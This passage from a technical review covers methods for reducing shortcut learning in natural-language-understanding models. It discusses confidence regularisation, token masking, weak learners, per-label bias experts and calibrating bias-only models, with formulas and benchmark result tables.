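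Utama et al. attribute the weak result to the training data. The overlap features alone classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly. β is above 0.8 for 53% of the pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most of the softened targets are close to uniform. For example, with two labels, a teacher probability of 0.95 and β = 0.9 give a target of only 0.57. Few unbiased pairs remain from which the model can learn other features. If this explanation is right, the method suits datasets in which the shortcut fails on a good share of examples.

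They tested this account by adding up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data and evaluating on about 10,000 others. As more pairs were added, ordinary BERT improved on non-duplicates and slowly got worse on duplicates. The shift was larger with the product of experts, which reached 93% on non-duplicates but lost a lot of accuracy on duplicates. With all 2,500 pairs, confidence regularisation scored 77.1% overall and ordinary BERT scored 71.6%.

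The added pairs made up less than 1% of the training data, so the method can make good use of a few counterexamples. But someone had to supply them, and they came from the same dataset as the test pairs. The experiment therefore shows what the method adds to a small amount of targeted data, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a heavily biased dataset without such data.

### Softening without a bias-only model

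Later work kept the softened targets but changed how examples are chosen for softening. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) measures a "shortcut degree" between 0 and 1 for each training example and smooths the teacher's output more as this degree rises. The measure draws on the finding that the features a model relies on follow a long-tailed distribution. As in confidence regularisation, the smoothing is used because models tie shortcut features too closely to particular labels and become overconfident when those features appear. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (Zirui He, 2024) also trains a student model on soft labels, and reports better out-of-distribution results on two language tasks while maintaining satisfactory in-distribution accuracy.

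### Masking suspected shortcut words

Softening a target makes the model less confident about a whole example, whereas masking hides particular tokens (words or word pieces) so that the model has to use the rest of the sentence. If a model classifies "Nobody is sleeping" as a contradiction mainly because of "nobody", hiding that word during training removes that cue.

Masking requires a way to find the suspicious tokens. Attribution methods do this by scoring each token's influence on the model's prediction. Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* compared four such methods on BERT. The simplest, which measures the length of the gradient vector for each token, identified shortcut tokens with a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients, and 0.31 for the gradient multiplied by the input. The choice of attribution method can therefore determine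 whether masking hides the shortcut or some other word.

A model could also adapt to a fixed mask by learning a new shortcut from the words that remain. Soft masking reduces this risk by hiding each influential token with some probability, so the model trains on a different version of the sentence in each pass through the data. To weaken strong shortcuts, *MiMu* (2025) first trains a source model whose confidence matches its predictions more closely. It then trains a target model with random masks, guided by the model's attention weights, so that the target model cannot concentrate on one fixed region of a text or image.

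*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies masking after a model has been trained. Its method, Shortcut Guardrail, needs neither the original training data nor a description of the shortcut. It uses gradient-based attribution on the biased model to find likely shortcut tokens, then trains a small add-on module with LoRA, a technique that adds a few trainable weights to a model. The training objective, masked contrastive learning, trains the model to produce similar representations of a text with and without individual tokens. This should reduce the effect of tokens that used to decide the label by themselves.

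The benchmark site Wizwand lists scores for Shortcut Guardrail in *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-ST* (2026), *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-Syn* (2026), *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection* (2026) and *Natural Language Inference on MultiNLI controlled shortcut injection* (2026). Researchers deliberately added the shortcuts used in the last two tests. JTT is a training-time method that trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. All figures are accuracies in per cent, either overall or for the worst-performing group.

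| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Guardrail | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Guardrail | Worst group, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-ST | 35.5 | 48.8 | 3.0 | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| Yelp-Syn | 41.9 | 53.0 | 3.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| CivilComments, added shortcut | 52.2 | 57.2 | 21.6 | 39.6 | 20.8 |
| MNLI, added shortcut | 27.0 | 32.3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The gains on reviews and toxic comments are large for a method that does not use the training data. On MNLI, Shortcut Guardrail raises accuracy only to about chance for three labels, and the worst group does not improve. Li and colleagues designed the method for single-token shortcuts. Word overlap does not depend on any single token, so these results give little reason to expect a gain on HANS.

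Attribution also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a word that the model is right to rely on, such as a genuine negation. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that regularisation against shortcuts can suppress features that do determine the label.

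## Weak models as a substitute for known shortcuts

The bias-only models described so far all require someone to find the shortcut first. For a new dataset, this search takes time and can miss a shortcut. A weak learner is a bias-only model made by limiting size or training data, without naming any shortcut. This relies on the hypothesis that a model with too little capacity or data to learn the task learns the shortcuts first.

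In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested this idea with an artificial shortcut. They put a number in front of the hypothesis sentence in 30% of MNLI's training pairs and made it match the label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on a test set where the number always matched the label and dropped to almost zero on one where it never did.

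Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for this behaviour in a simplified network with two labels. Let α be the share of training examples that fit the shortcut, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and of the genuine feature. If

β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

then early in training the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of a coin flip, on every example that fits the shortcut, and above log 2 on every example that contradicts it. At α = 0.9 the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the genuine feature, and at α = 0.6 more than five times. A weak learner should therefore find strong and reliable shortcuts but may miss the rest.

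### A weak learner with 4 million parameters

Sanh and colleagues use TinyBERT, a pretrained model with two layers and about 4 million parameters, as the weak learner for BERT-base. They fine-tune it on the full training set, then train BERT with the plain product of experts. TinyBERT classifies 67% of MNLI examples correctly. On HANS, it gets 99.8% of entailments right but only 0.4% of non-entailments, so it almost always predicts entailment when the words overlap.

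BERT gets large updates from training examples that TinyBERT misclassifies with high confidence, roughly ordinary updates from examples where TinyBERT's confidence is low, and almost none from examples that TinyBERT classifies correctly with high confidence. MNLI has many examples of each kind.

To find out what TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of its most confident errors on the training data by hand. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them and entailment in 51%. Wrong predictions of contradiction where the hypothesis contained a negation made up 43% of the 1,000 errors, and wrong predictions of entailment where the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words made up another 43%. For example, TinyBERT predicted contradiction for a pair in which the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything".

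These are the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI, and TinyBERT learned both without the researchers specifying either one. The analysis is less informative about other shortcuts because the researchers sorted the errors into categories they already knew, though they did notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction. They also don't report how many ordinary MNLI pairs share five words, which is not unusual for long sentences.

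The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six runs. The model in the last row was trained on the product's loss plus the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which had a weight of 0.3.

| Model | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 ± 0.1 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 26.7 ± 6.2 |
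| BERT, product | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 0.6 | 81.1 ± 8.1 | 56.4 ± 5.9 |
| BERT, product plus cross-entropy | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.8 | 41.4 ± 8.3 |

The product more than doubles accuracy on HANS non-entailments, but accuracy falls by 17 points on entailments and by three on MNLI. Averaged over the two HANS labels, accuracy rises from 62.4% to 68.8%, about the same as Clark and colleagues achieved with features designed for word overlap. This average improves when the hypothesis is a contiguous sequence from the premise (55% to 61%) or a grammatical unit of it (59% to 70%). It falls from about 76% to 73% under the broadest rule, which allows the hypothesis to use any words from the premise.

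The bell-curve calculation applied to PAWS above is less favourable to the method. It puts the scores of entailments and non-entailments 1.46 standard deviations apart for ordinary BERT and 1.04 apart for BERT trained with the product of experts. On this measure, BERT got worse at telling the two apart and gained accuracy by answering "entailment" less often. The calculation is rough, since it pools three kinds of pairs and is sensitive to small changes near 98%, but it suggests that much of the thirty-point gain on non-entailments comes from a shift in threshold.

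Adding cross-entropy recovers most of the lost accuracy on MNLI and on entailments but loses about half the gain on non-entailments, because it rewards the shortcut again. In the earlier group of pairs, 90% are entailments and only the shortcut is informative. The main model learns an entailment probability of 0.90 there under ordinary training. With an accurate bias-only model, it learns a uniform 0.33 under the pure product and about 0.66 under the combined loss.

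Results on other data are mixed:

- On FEVER-Symmetric, the product raises accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% and the combined loss raises it to 57.9%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who named the claim as the source of the shortcut, reached 66.3%.
- On Adversarial SQuAD, F1 rises from 54.0 to 54.9 with the product and 56.8 with the combined loss. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT learns more useful information on this task, so removing all of it does harm.
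- After training on SNLI, the product raises accuracy on the science questions of SciTail from 69.7% to 74.1%, but lowers it from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark. Over six such datasets, the average gain is 0.3 points for the product and 0.9 for the combined loss, even though the researchers tuned the weight of the cross-entropy separately for each dataset.

### When the weak learner is too capable

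Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with weak learners of up to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose and its accuracy on MNLI fell, slowly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak learner, BERT scored 97% on non-entailments, 3% on entailments and 28% on MNLI.

They describe this as better out-of-distribution generalisation at the expense of in-distribution accuracy. But the average of 97% and 3% is 50%, the same as a model would score by never answering "entailment". The 28% on MNLI is below the 33% expected from random guessing, so BERT had learned to avoid correct answers. Few examples are left for BERT to learn from, and the obvious answer is wrong on many of them, as with the strong bias-only models that Clark and colleagues tried.

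Researchers therefore have to choose the size of the weak learner, and choosing it by the non-entailment score alone would lead them to the worst option. Even without a challenge set, they can at least detect the extreme case from accuracy on MNLI.

### A small sample instead of a small model

Utama and colleagues limit the training data instead of the model. Their weak learner is a second BERT-base, fine-tuned for three passes on 2,000 random MNLI examples. For Quora Question Pairs, they use 500 examples and four passes. They choose these settings without looking at a challenge set. Instead, they require the weak learner to classify 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly and to assign a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. After a single pass, most of its probabilities were around 0.4, too low to single out biased examples. The extra passes make its probabilities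 much too high for its accuracy.

A weak learner of this kind picks up several shortcuts at once, so it down-weights more examples than a model of one shortcut does. Utama and colleagues counteract this by annealing, which gradually flattens the weak learner's probabilities during training:

b_k ← b_k^α / (b_1^α + … + b_K^α)

The exponent α falls linearly from 1 at the first step to a minimum of a at the last. The paper uses a = 0.8, which turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 into 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. With a = 0, the probabilities would all be equal by the end, and the last steps would be ordinary fine-tuning.

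The table compares weak learners with bias-only models of known shortcuts. Utama and colleagues took the results for the bias-only models from earlier papers. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and those for the weak learners are averages of five runs.

| Training method | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.5 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | known shortcut | 83.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
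| Reweighting | weak learner | 81.4 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| Reweighting | weak learner, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 65.5 |
| Product | known shortcut | 83.0 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Product | weak learner | 80.7 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
| Product | weak learner, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | known shortcut | 84.3 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | weak learner | 83.9 | 67.7 | 66.1 |
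| Confidence regularisation | weak learner, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 66.0 |

The weak learner does about as well as the overlap features on HANS but loses more accuracy on MNLI. Annealing recovers about a point of that lost accuracy for reweighting and product of experts. The FEVER comparison is less reliable because the 66.2% for product of experts with a known shortcut comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose ordinary BERT scored 56.5% rather than 63.1%. Their gain was therefore about ten points, not three. They probably used a different version of the test set.

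On PAWS, Utama and colleagues report that product training with the weak learner raises F1 on non-duplicates from 17.6 to 69.4 and lowers it on duplicates from 48.7 to 44.1. A model that called every pair a non-duplicate would score about 82 on non-duplicates and zero on duplicates, so the large gain is again partly over-correction. With reweighting, the trade-off stayed reasonable as they lowered a to 0.6. At a = 0 the model fell back to the level of ordinary training, so BERT can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

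The best argument for using a weak model instead of specifying the shortcut comes from results on other inference datasets. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested it on four of these datasets without tuning for them. With the overlap features, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. With the weak model, it rose on all four, by an average of 1.1 points. Most of that average comes from a three-point gain on SICK, and the other three gains are half a point or less. The paper gives no standard deviations for these scores.

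A different random sample could produce a different weak learner. Utama and colleagues trained ten. They split MNLI's development data by whether a simple overlap classifier gets each pair right, and the weak learners scored 79% to 85% on the pairs it gets right and 56% to 59% on the others. When the data was split by a hypothesis-only classifier instead, they scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%, respectively. One further run failed to learn anything and stayed at 33%, which is easy to notice and discard.

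### One bias expert per label

In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that the softmax makes weak learners less biased than they should be. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, evidence against one label raises the probabilities of the others. In their tests on MNLI and FEVER, models trained on all labels together gained confidence more slowly on examples that fit a shortcut, and started getting the counterexamples right sooner, than models trained on one label at a time.

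Their alternative trains a separate binary classifier for each label, which they call a bias expert. For MNLI, one expert separates entailment from everything else, another contradiction, and another neutral. Each is the size of TinyBERT. An ordinary TinyBERT, trained beforehand, determines how much each example counts. If q is the probability it gives the correct label and e is the expert's probability that the example has the expert's own label, the loss is

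−q^α · log e for examples that have the expert's label

−(1 − q)^α · log(1 − e) for all others

The entailment expert therefore learns mainly from easy entailments, and from contradictions and neutral pairs that TinyBERT gets wrong. This keeps it from learning the cues for the other labels. The effect is mild at α = 0.2, the value used for MNLI, where an entailment with q = 0.9 has a weight of 0.98 and one with q = 0.05 still has a weight of 0.55. A softmax over the experts' outputs then gives the bias-only probabilities for the usual product, and cross-entropy is added to the loss with a weight of 0.3.

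The main model scores 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI, compared with 67.9% and 83.3% for Sanh and colleagues' combined loss. It is right on 93.5% of HANS entailments and 51.8% of non-entailments. By the bell-curve calculation, the two classes are 1.56 standard deviations apart, slightly more than for ordinary BERT, so this gain is harder to explain as a shifted threshold. Most of the gain comes from the broadest rule, where accuracy on non-entailments rises from 66% to 84%, but accuracy is still only 26% on non-entailments with contiguous sequences.

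Using three small models instead of one does not explain the improvement. When Jeon and colleagues replaced the experts with an ensemble of three weak learners trained on all labels, the HANS score was 67.9%, or 68.5% with the weighting by q. Using one expert per label without that weighting gave 70.0%.

The method also reaches 68.1% on FEVER-Symmetric and 58.1% on PAWS. The PAWS figure is higher than with the earlier weak learners, but below the roughly 69% a model gets by always answering "not a paraphrase". Quora Question Pairs has only two labels, so splitting the task by label changes nothing there. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that α is hard to set without a challenge set, and leave for later work how to tune it without information about the shortcut.

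### Comparing the words that two models use

In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar make the use of the product depend on whether BERT and the bias-only model rely on the same words. For each training example, they score every token in both models by multiplying the gradient of the predicted label's logit by the token's embedding and taking the length of the result. The cosine similarity of the two lists of scores, ρ, lies between 0 and 1. The loss is then

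L = ρ*·L_product + α·(1 − ρ*)·L_cross-entropy, with ρ* = ρ^(p̂_y^β)

where p̂_y is the combined probability of the correct label. Suppose the two models rely on different words, with ρ = 0.3, and β = 1. If their combined prediction is right with a probability of 0.95, ρ* is 0.32 and ordinary cross-entropy dominates, so BERT keeps learning from an example that the product would nearly ignore. If the combined probability is only 0.1, ρ* rises to 0.89 and the product dominates.

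On MNLI, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model, Modarressi and colleagues' attribution method scores 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% on ordinary data over six runs. When they reran Sanh and colleagues' methods, the plain product scored 68.0% on HANS and 81.1% on ordinary data, and the combined loss scored 66.6% and 83.3%. Attribution therefore gives a slightly better compromise between the two scores.

For FEVER, the bias-only model was a BERT trained on claims alone, so the method again relied on a shortcut known in advance. With attribution, it scored 67.0% on the symmetric pairs, compared with 65.2% for the same bias-only model without attribution and 62.6% for TinyBERT with the combined loss. Using a bias-only model that targets the claim thus helped more than comparing attributions, which added 1.8 points, within the standard deviation of about two points.

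Such comparisons are also uncertain, because Modarressi and colleagues found large discrepancies between the published results and their own when they reran the published code. They got 62.6% for TinyBERT with the combined loss, almost five points above the figure that Sanh and colleagues reported, but they also repaired badly encoded brackets in the FEVER data, which may explain part of the difference.

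### Easy examples and biased examples

All these methods treat a confident correct answer from the weak learner as a sign of a shortcut. But an example can also be easy because it is typical, such as a premise-hypothesis pair that only requires knowing that dogs are animals. TinyBERT can use that fact, unlike a bias-only model that sees only the hypothesis, and the product then removes most of the training signal that would teach it to BERT.

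Weak learners seem to learn more than shortcuts. TinyBERT gets 67% on MNLI, well above the 52.5% that He and colleagues got from hypotheses alone. Utama and colleagues' weak learners correctly classified 56% to 59% of the pairs that the overlap classifier gets wrong, compared with a third for guessing. Other shortcuts may explain some of this extra accuracy, but probably not all of it.

Sanh and colleagues' results on the hard subset also indicate that the product removed something BERT needed for these examples. If it removed only shortcuts, accuracy should rise on examples where the hypothesis-only shortcut fails. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the version in the table, and by 1.1 points, from 76.7% to 75.6%, on hard examples from genres absent from the training data. After training on SNLI, it fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on SNLI's hard subset.

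Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that BERT and a bias-only model often rely on different words, and that the same is true of BERT and TinyBERT. The disagreement was greatest with TinyBERT on FEVER, which they suggest may explain why TinyBERT works poorly as a weak learner there. The models disagreed most often when the evidence supported the claim and least often when it refuted the claim. They therefore propose weights that also depend on the label, with less down-weighting for supported claims.

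Experiments on images suggest that down-weighting typical examples also brings little benefit. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training photographs of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and the same line through test photographs of another class. The network misclassified nearly all of those test photographs when the 100 training photographs were the hardest to recognise without the line, but almost none when they were the easiest. With the easiest photographs, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

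The same pattern appeared in portraits where glasses served as a shortcut for "male". Removing up to 97% of the pictures with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not help, while removing the hardest tenth did. A weak learner that relies on glasses would classify both the easy and the hard pictures with glasses correctly, so the product of experts would down-weight the few harmful pictures together with many harmless ones.

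Separating the two requires knowing how hard an example would be without its shortcut, which a single loss value cannot show. Fazla and Hashemi show that removing the background from bird photographs changes a standard difficulty score considerably, so a common bird can score as harder than an unusual one just because of its background. Weaker shortcuts cause a different problem. Mulchandani and Kim found that when half or fewer of the men wore glasses, the pictures with glasses were spread evenly over the whole range of difficulty. A weak learner could not have picked out these pictures, although the shortcut still caused many errors.

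The weak learner's confident errors are also likely to include mislabelled examples. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) sorts training examples by how a model's predictions on them change during training, and finds that the hard-to-learn ones are often labelling mistakes. Sanh and colleagues found that the examples on which TinyBERT is certain and wrong are among the hard-to-learn ones, so the product gives its largest updates to the examples most likely to have a wrong label. One of the pairs they print may be mislabelled. Its premise is a question about what explains the inconsistencies in a book, its hypothesis is that nothing can explain them, and its label is "entailment".

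One such method gives a model extra training on examples it learned and then forgot. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee and colleagues (2022) conclude that the resulting improvement does not come from counterexamples to the shortcut. They also find that existing debiasing methods do little about the reverse of the overlap shortcut, in which low overlap leads a model to answer "non-entailment". HANS cannot be used to detect this failure because all its pairs have high overlap.

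Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights after ordinary fine-tuning instead of judging individual examples. For each weight matrix, they use singular value decomposition to split the change made by fine-tuning into components ordered by size, and keep only the largest 5% to 20%. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, FEVER, Quora Question Pairs and a set of toxic comments. The accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it shrank by 23% to 68%, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

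The smallest reduction was on MNLI. Sun and Troitskii picked the share of components to keep by looking at the gap itself, which requires knowing the shortcut, so the figures are a best case. Sun and Troitskii also can't yet tell how much of the effect comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning.

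## When the bias-only model's probabilities are wrong

For product training to cancel a shortcut exactly, the bias-only model's probabilities must match the actual shares of the labels. Nothing guarantees this match, whether the bias-only model uses a known shortcut or is a weak learner. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that common bias-only models give inaccurate probabilities. Correcting these before training the main model improved most of the paper's results.

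### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the labels occur. For example, if it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be right. A model that is also right 80% of the time but always gives a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large networks tend to be overconfident. It suggests that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident.

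The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of examples. This covers only the label that the model rates highest, whereas the product uses the probabilities of all labels. Xiong and colleagues therefore use a classwise version from Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*:

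error = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_j (n_kj / n) · |f_kj − m_kj|

Here K is the number of labels and n is the number of examples. Bin j for label k holds n_kj examples for which the model gives that label similar probabilities. A fraction f_kj of these examples have label k, and the average probability the model gives the label is m_kj. If the model gives entailment a probability of 0.99 for every pair in a bin, but only 90% of the pairs are entailments, the gap between m_kj and f_kj is nine percentage points.

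The measured calibration error depends partly on the choice of bins. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) warn that such choices make comparisons between papers unreliable in *CalArena*, a benchmark with nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. A bias-only model can also have a low error without being useful. Kull and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the overall label frequencies for every example is almost perfectly calibrated. On MNLI, such a bias-only model would give each label a probability of about a third, and product training would be the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

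### What the main model learns

The cross-entropy loss is lowest, on average, when the prediction equals the true distribution of the labels. In product training the prediction is the renormalised product p_k·b_k, so the ideal main model makes this product match P(k | x), the true probability of label k given the whole input x. Dividing by b_k gives

p_k = (P(k | x) / b_k) / (P(1 | x) / b_1 + … + P(K | x) / b_K)

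An error in the bias-only probabilities b_k therefore passes directly into the main model. Dividing by the b_k leaves exactly the prediction that the rest of the input supports if the b_k are correct, the labels are equally common, and the independence assumption of Clark and colleagues holds.

Suppose a task has two labels, 90% of the pairs with high word overlap are entailments, and overlap is the only evidence. If the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90, the quotients of true to predicted probability are 0.9/0.9 and 0.1/0.1, so the main model gives entailment 0.50 and favors neither label. If the bias-only model gives 0.99, the quotients are 0.91 and 10, and the main model over-corrects, giving entailment 0.08. If the bias-only model gives 0.70, the quotients are 1.29 and 0.33, and the main model keeps much of the shortcut, giving entailment 0.79.

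The table adds two cases in which the rest of the pair also provides evidence. Each cell gives the main model's probability of entailment, assuming two equally common labels.

| Bias-only probability for entailment | No other evidence | Other evidence gives entailment 0.80 | Other evidence gives entailment 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
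| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Overestimating by nine points does more damage here than underestimating by twenty because the division acts on odds. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.99 is 99 to 1, so the overconfident model shifts the main model's odds by a factor of 11. The underconfident one shifts them by a factor of about 4. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split of the log-odds into content and shortcut to correct large language models at test time, without retraining.

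Inverse reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1/b_y, has the same problem because its ideal main model is the same as that of product-of-experts. In the example, a correct bias-only model gives entailments a weight of 1.11 and counterexamples a weight of 10, so the two labels have equal total weight. If the bias-only model instead gives entailment a probability of 0.99, each counterexample has a weight of 100.

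Mikula and colleagues found the extreme case in question answering, where their bias-only models often gave probabilities close to 1 on biased examples. This forced the main model to avoid the correct answers on those examples completely. The researchers had to rescale the probabilities for both the learned mixin and confidence regularisation, and the best scale differed between shortcuts.

### When an error changes the predicted label

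A wrong probability from the bias-only model doesn't reduce the main model's accuracy as long as the main model still ranks the correct label first. Xiong and colleagues prove two theorems about when the ranking changes. Both assume that there are two equally common labels, that shortcut features are independent of other features given the label, and that the main model reaches the ideal solution.

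A theorem on out-of-distribution accuracy relates the bias-only model's calibration error to debiasing performance. Both are measured over the group of all examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability. Calibration error is the difference between that probability and the share of the group that actually has the label. Debiasing performance is the share of the group on which the main model chooses the same label as an ideal predictor that ignores the shortcut. Once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, debiasing performance declines as the error grows. Below the threshold, the error may not affect performance.

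The threshold depends on l_0, ε and α. Within the group, the true probability of the label given the shortcut must be within ε of l_0. The third quantity, α, is the certainty of the other evidence on the example where that evidence is weakest. If α is 0.80, the evidence apart from the shortcut favours one label by at least four to one on every example.

In the overlap example, with α = 0.80, the main model chooses the right label for every pair as long as the bias-only probability is between 0.69 and 0.97. With α = 0.60, the safe range shrinks to between 0.86 and 0.93. Weaker evidence is easier to outweigh, so a smaller calibration error can change the label. Xiong et al. argue that this makes calibration especially important in language tasks, where people often disagree about the right label and the evidence is less certain.

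Their theorem on in-distribution accuracy compares the main model with the best possible predictor on the training distribution, which also uses the shortcut. The main model and this predictor choose different labels exactly when the bias-only model gives the predictor's label a higher probability than its true probability given the whole input. Suppose the bias-only model correctly gives entailment a probability of 0.90 based on overlap. The main model still labels a pair as entailment if its overall probability of entailment is 0.95, but labels a pair at 0.85 as non-entailment. This second result is intended, because the evidence apart from overlap points to non-entailment. If the bias-only model wrongly gives 0.99 instead, the main model also labels the pair at 0.95 as non-entailment, even though its other evidence favours entailment.

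Making an overconfident bias-only model less confident can improve accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. If the bias-only model is underconfident, making it more confident strengthens the debiasing and may lower in-distribution accuracy.

### Adding a calibration stage

Xiong and colleagues propose MoCaD, short for modelling, calibrating and debiasing. It trains a bias-only model as usual, fits a small function to correct that model's probabilities, and then trains the main model with the corrected probabilities. The last stage can use any existing way to combine the two models.

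One of the two correction functions they tested is temperature scaling. It divides all the bias-only model's logits by a single number T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy:

b̃ = softmax(s / T)

Temperature scaling is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. With two labels, T = 2.1 turns 0.99 into 0.90. The annealing that Utama and colleagues used with their weak learner is also temperature scaling, but T rises from 1 to 1.25 on a fixed schedule instead of being fitted to data.

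Temperature scaling changes the confidence of a prediction without changing the order of the labels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that it is the only linear scaling method that always leaves the predicted label unchanged. Because it adjusts only one number, it cannot correct a model that overstates the probability of one label and understates that of another.

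Dirichlet calibration can, because it mixes the log-probabilities of all the labels:

b̃ = softmax(W·log b + c)

W is a K-by-K matrix and c is a list of K numbers, so three labels need twelve parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is zero. The name comes from the assumption that the model's predictions for examples of each label follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. A penalty on c and on the off-diagonal entries of W limits overfitting. Kull and colleagues found that such functions often beat temperature scaling when suitable penalties are used, and *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports further gains from better penalties.

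The table gives the classwise calibration error of four bias-only models, in percentage points. The weak learner is a BERT model trained on a small part of MNLI, as in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

| Bias-only model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, MNLI | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Claim only, FEVER | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Hypothesis only, MNLI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
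| Weak learner, MNLI | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

A single temperature fixes most of the weak learner's error but little of the error in the overlap and claim-only models, so those two probably give particular labels too much or too little probability. The overlap model's error may come from its training data, in which Clark et al. balanced entailments and non-entailments, although only about a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments. This balancing doubles the odds of entailment and turns a correct probability of 0.90 into 0.95. Xiong et al. followed the same design. If they kept the balancing, the numbers in c could undo its effect, but a temperature could not.

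### Results with known shortcuts

Xiong and colleagues trained BERT five times with each combination of method and correction. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent with standard deviations. The MNLI and HANS columns use the overlap model, and the FEVER columns use the claim-only model.

| Training method | Correction | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
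|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 56.5 ± 0.9 | 63.9 ± 0.9 |
| Product | none | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 3.4 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 62.0 ± 1.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 |
| Product | temperature | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 2.8 | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 63.3 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 0.8 |
| Product | Dirichlet | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 87.1 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 0.8 |
| Inverse reweighting | none | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 68.4 ± 1.2 | 84.3 ± 0.8 | 60.8 ± 1.2 | 65.2 ± 1.0 |
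| Inverse reweighting | Dirichlet | 83.7 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 1.3 | 87.0 ± 0.8 | 63.8 ± 2.2 | 68.2 ± 1.7 |
| Learned mixin | none | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 65.5 ± 3.7 | 84.7 ± 1.8 | 59.8 ± 2.7 | 65.3 ± 1.1 |
| Learned mixin | Dirichlet | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 62.7 ± 2.6 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 61.5 ± 2.4 | 67.1 ± 1.3 |

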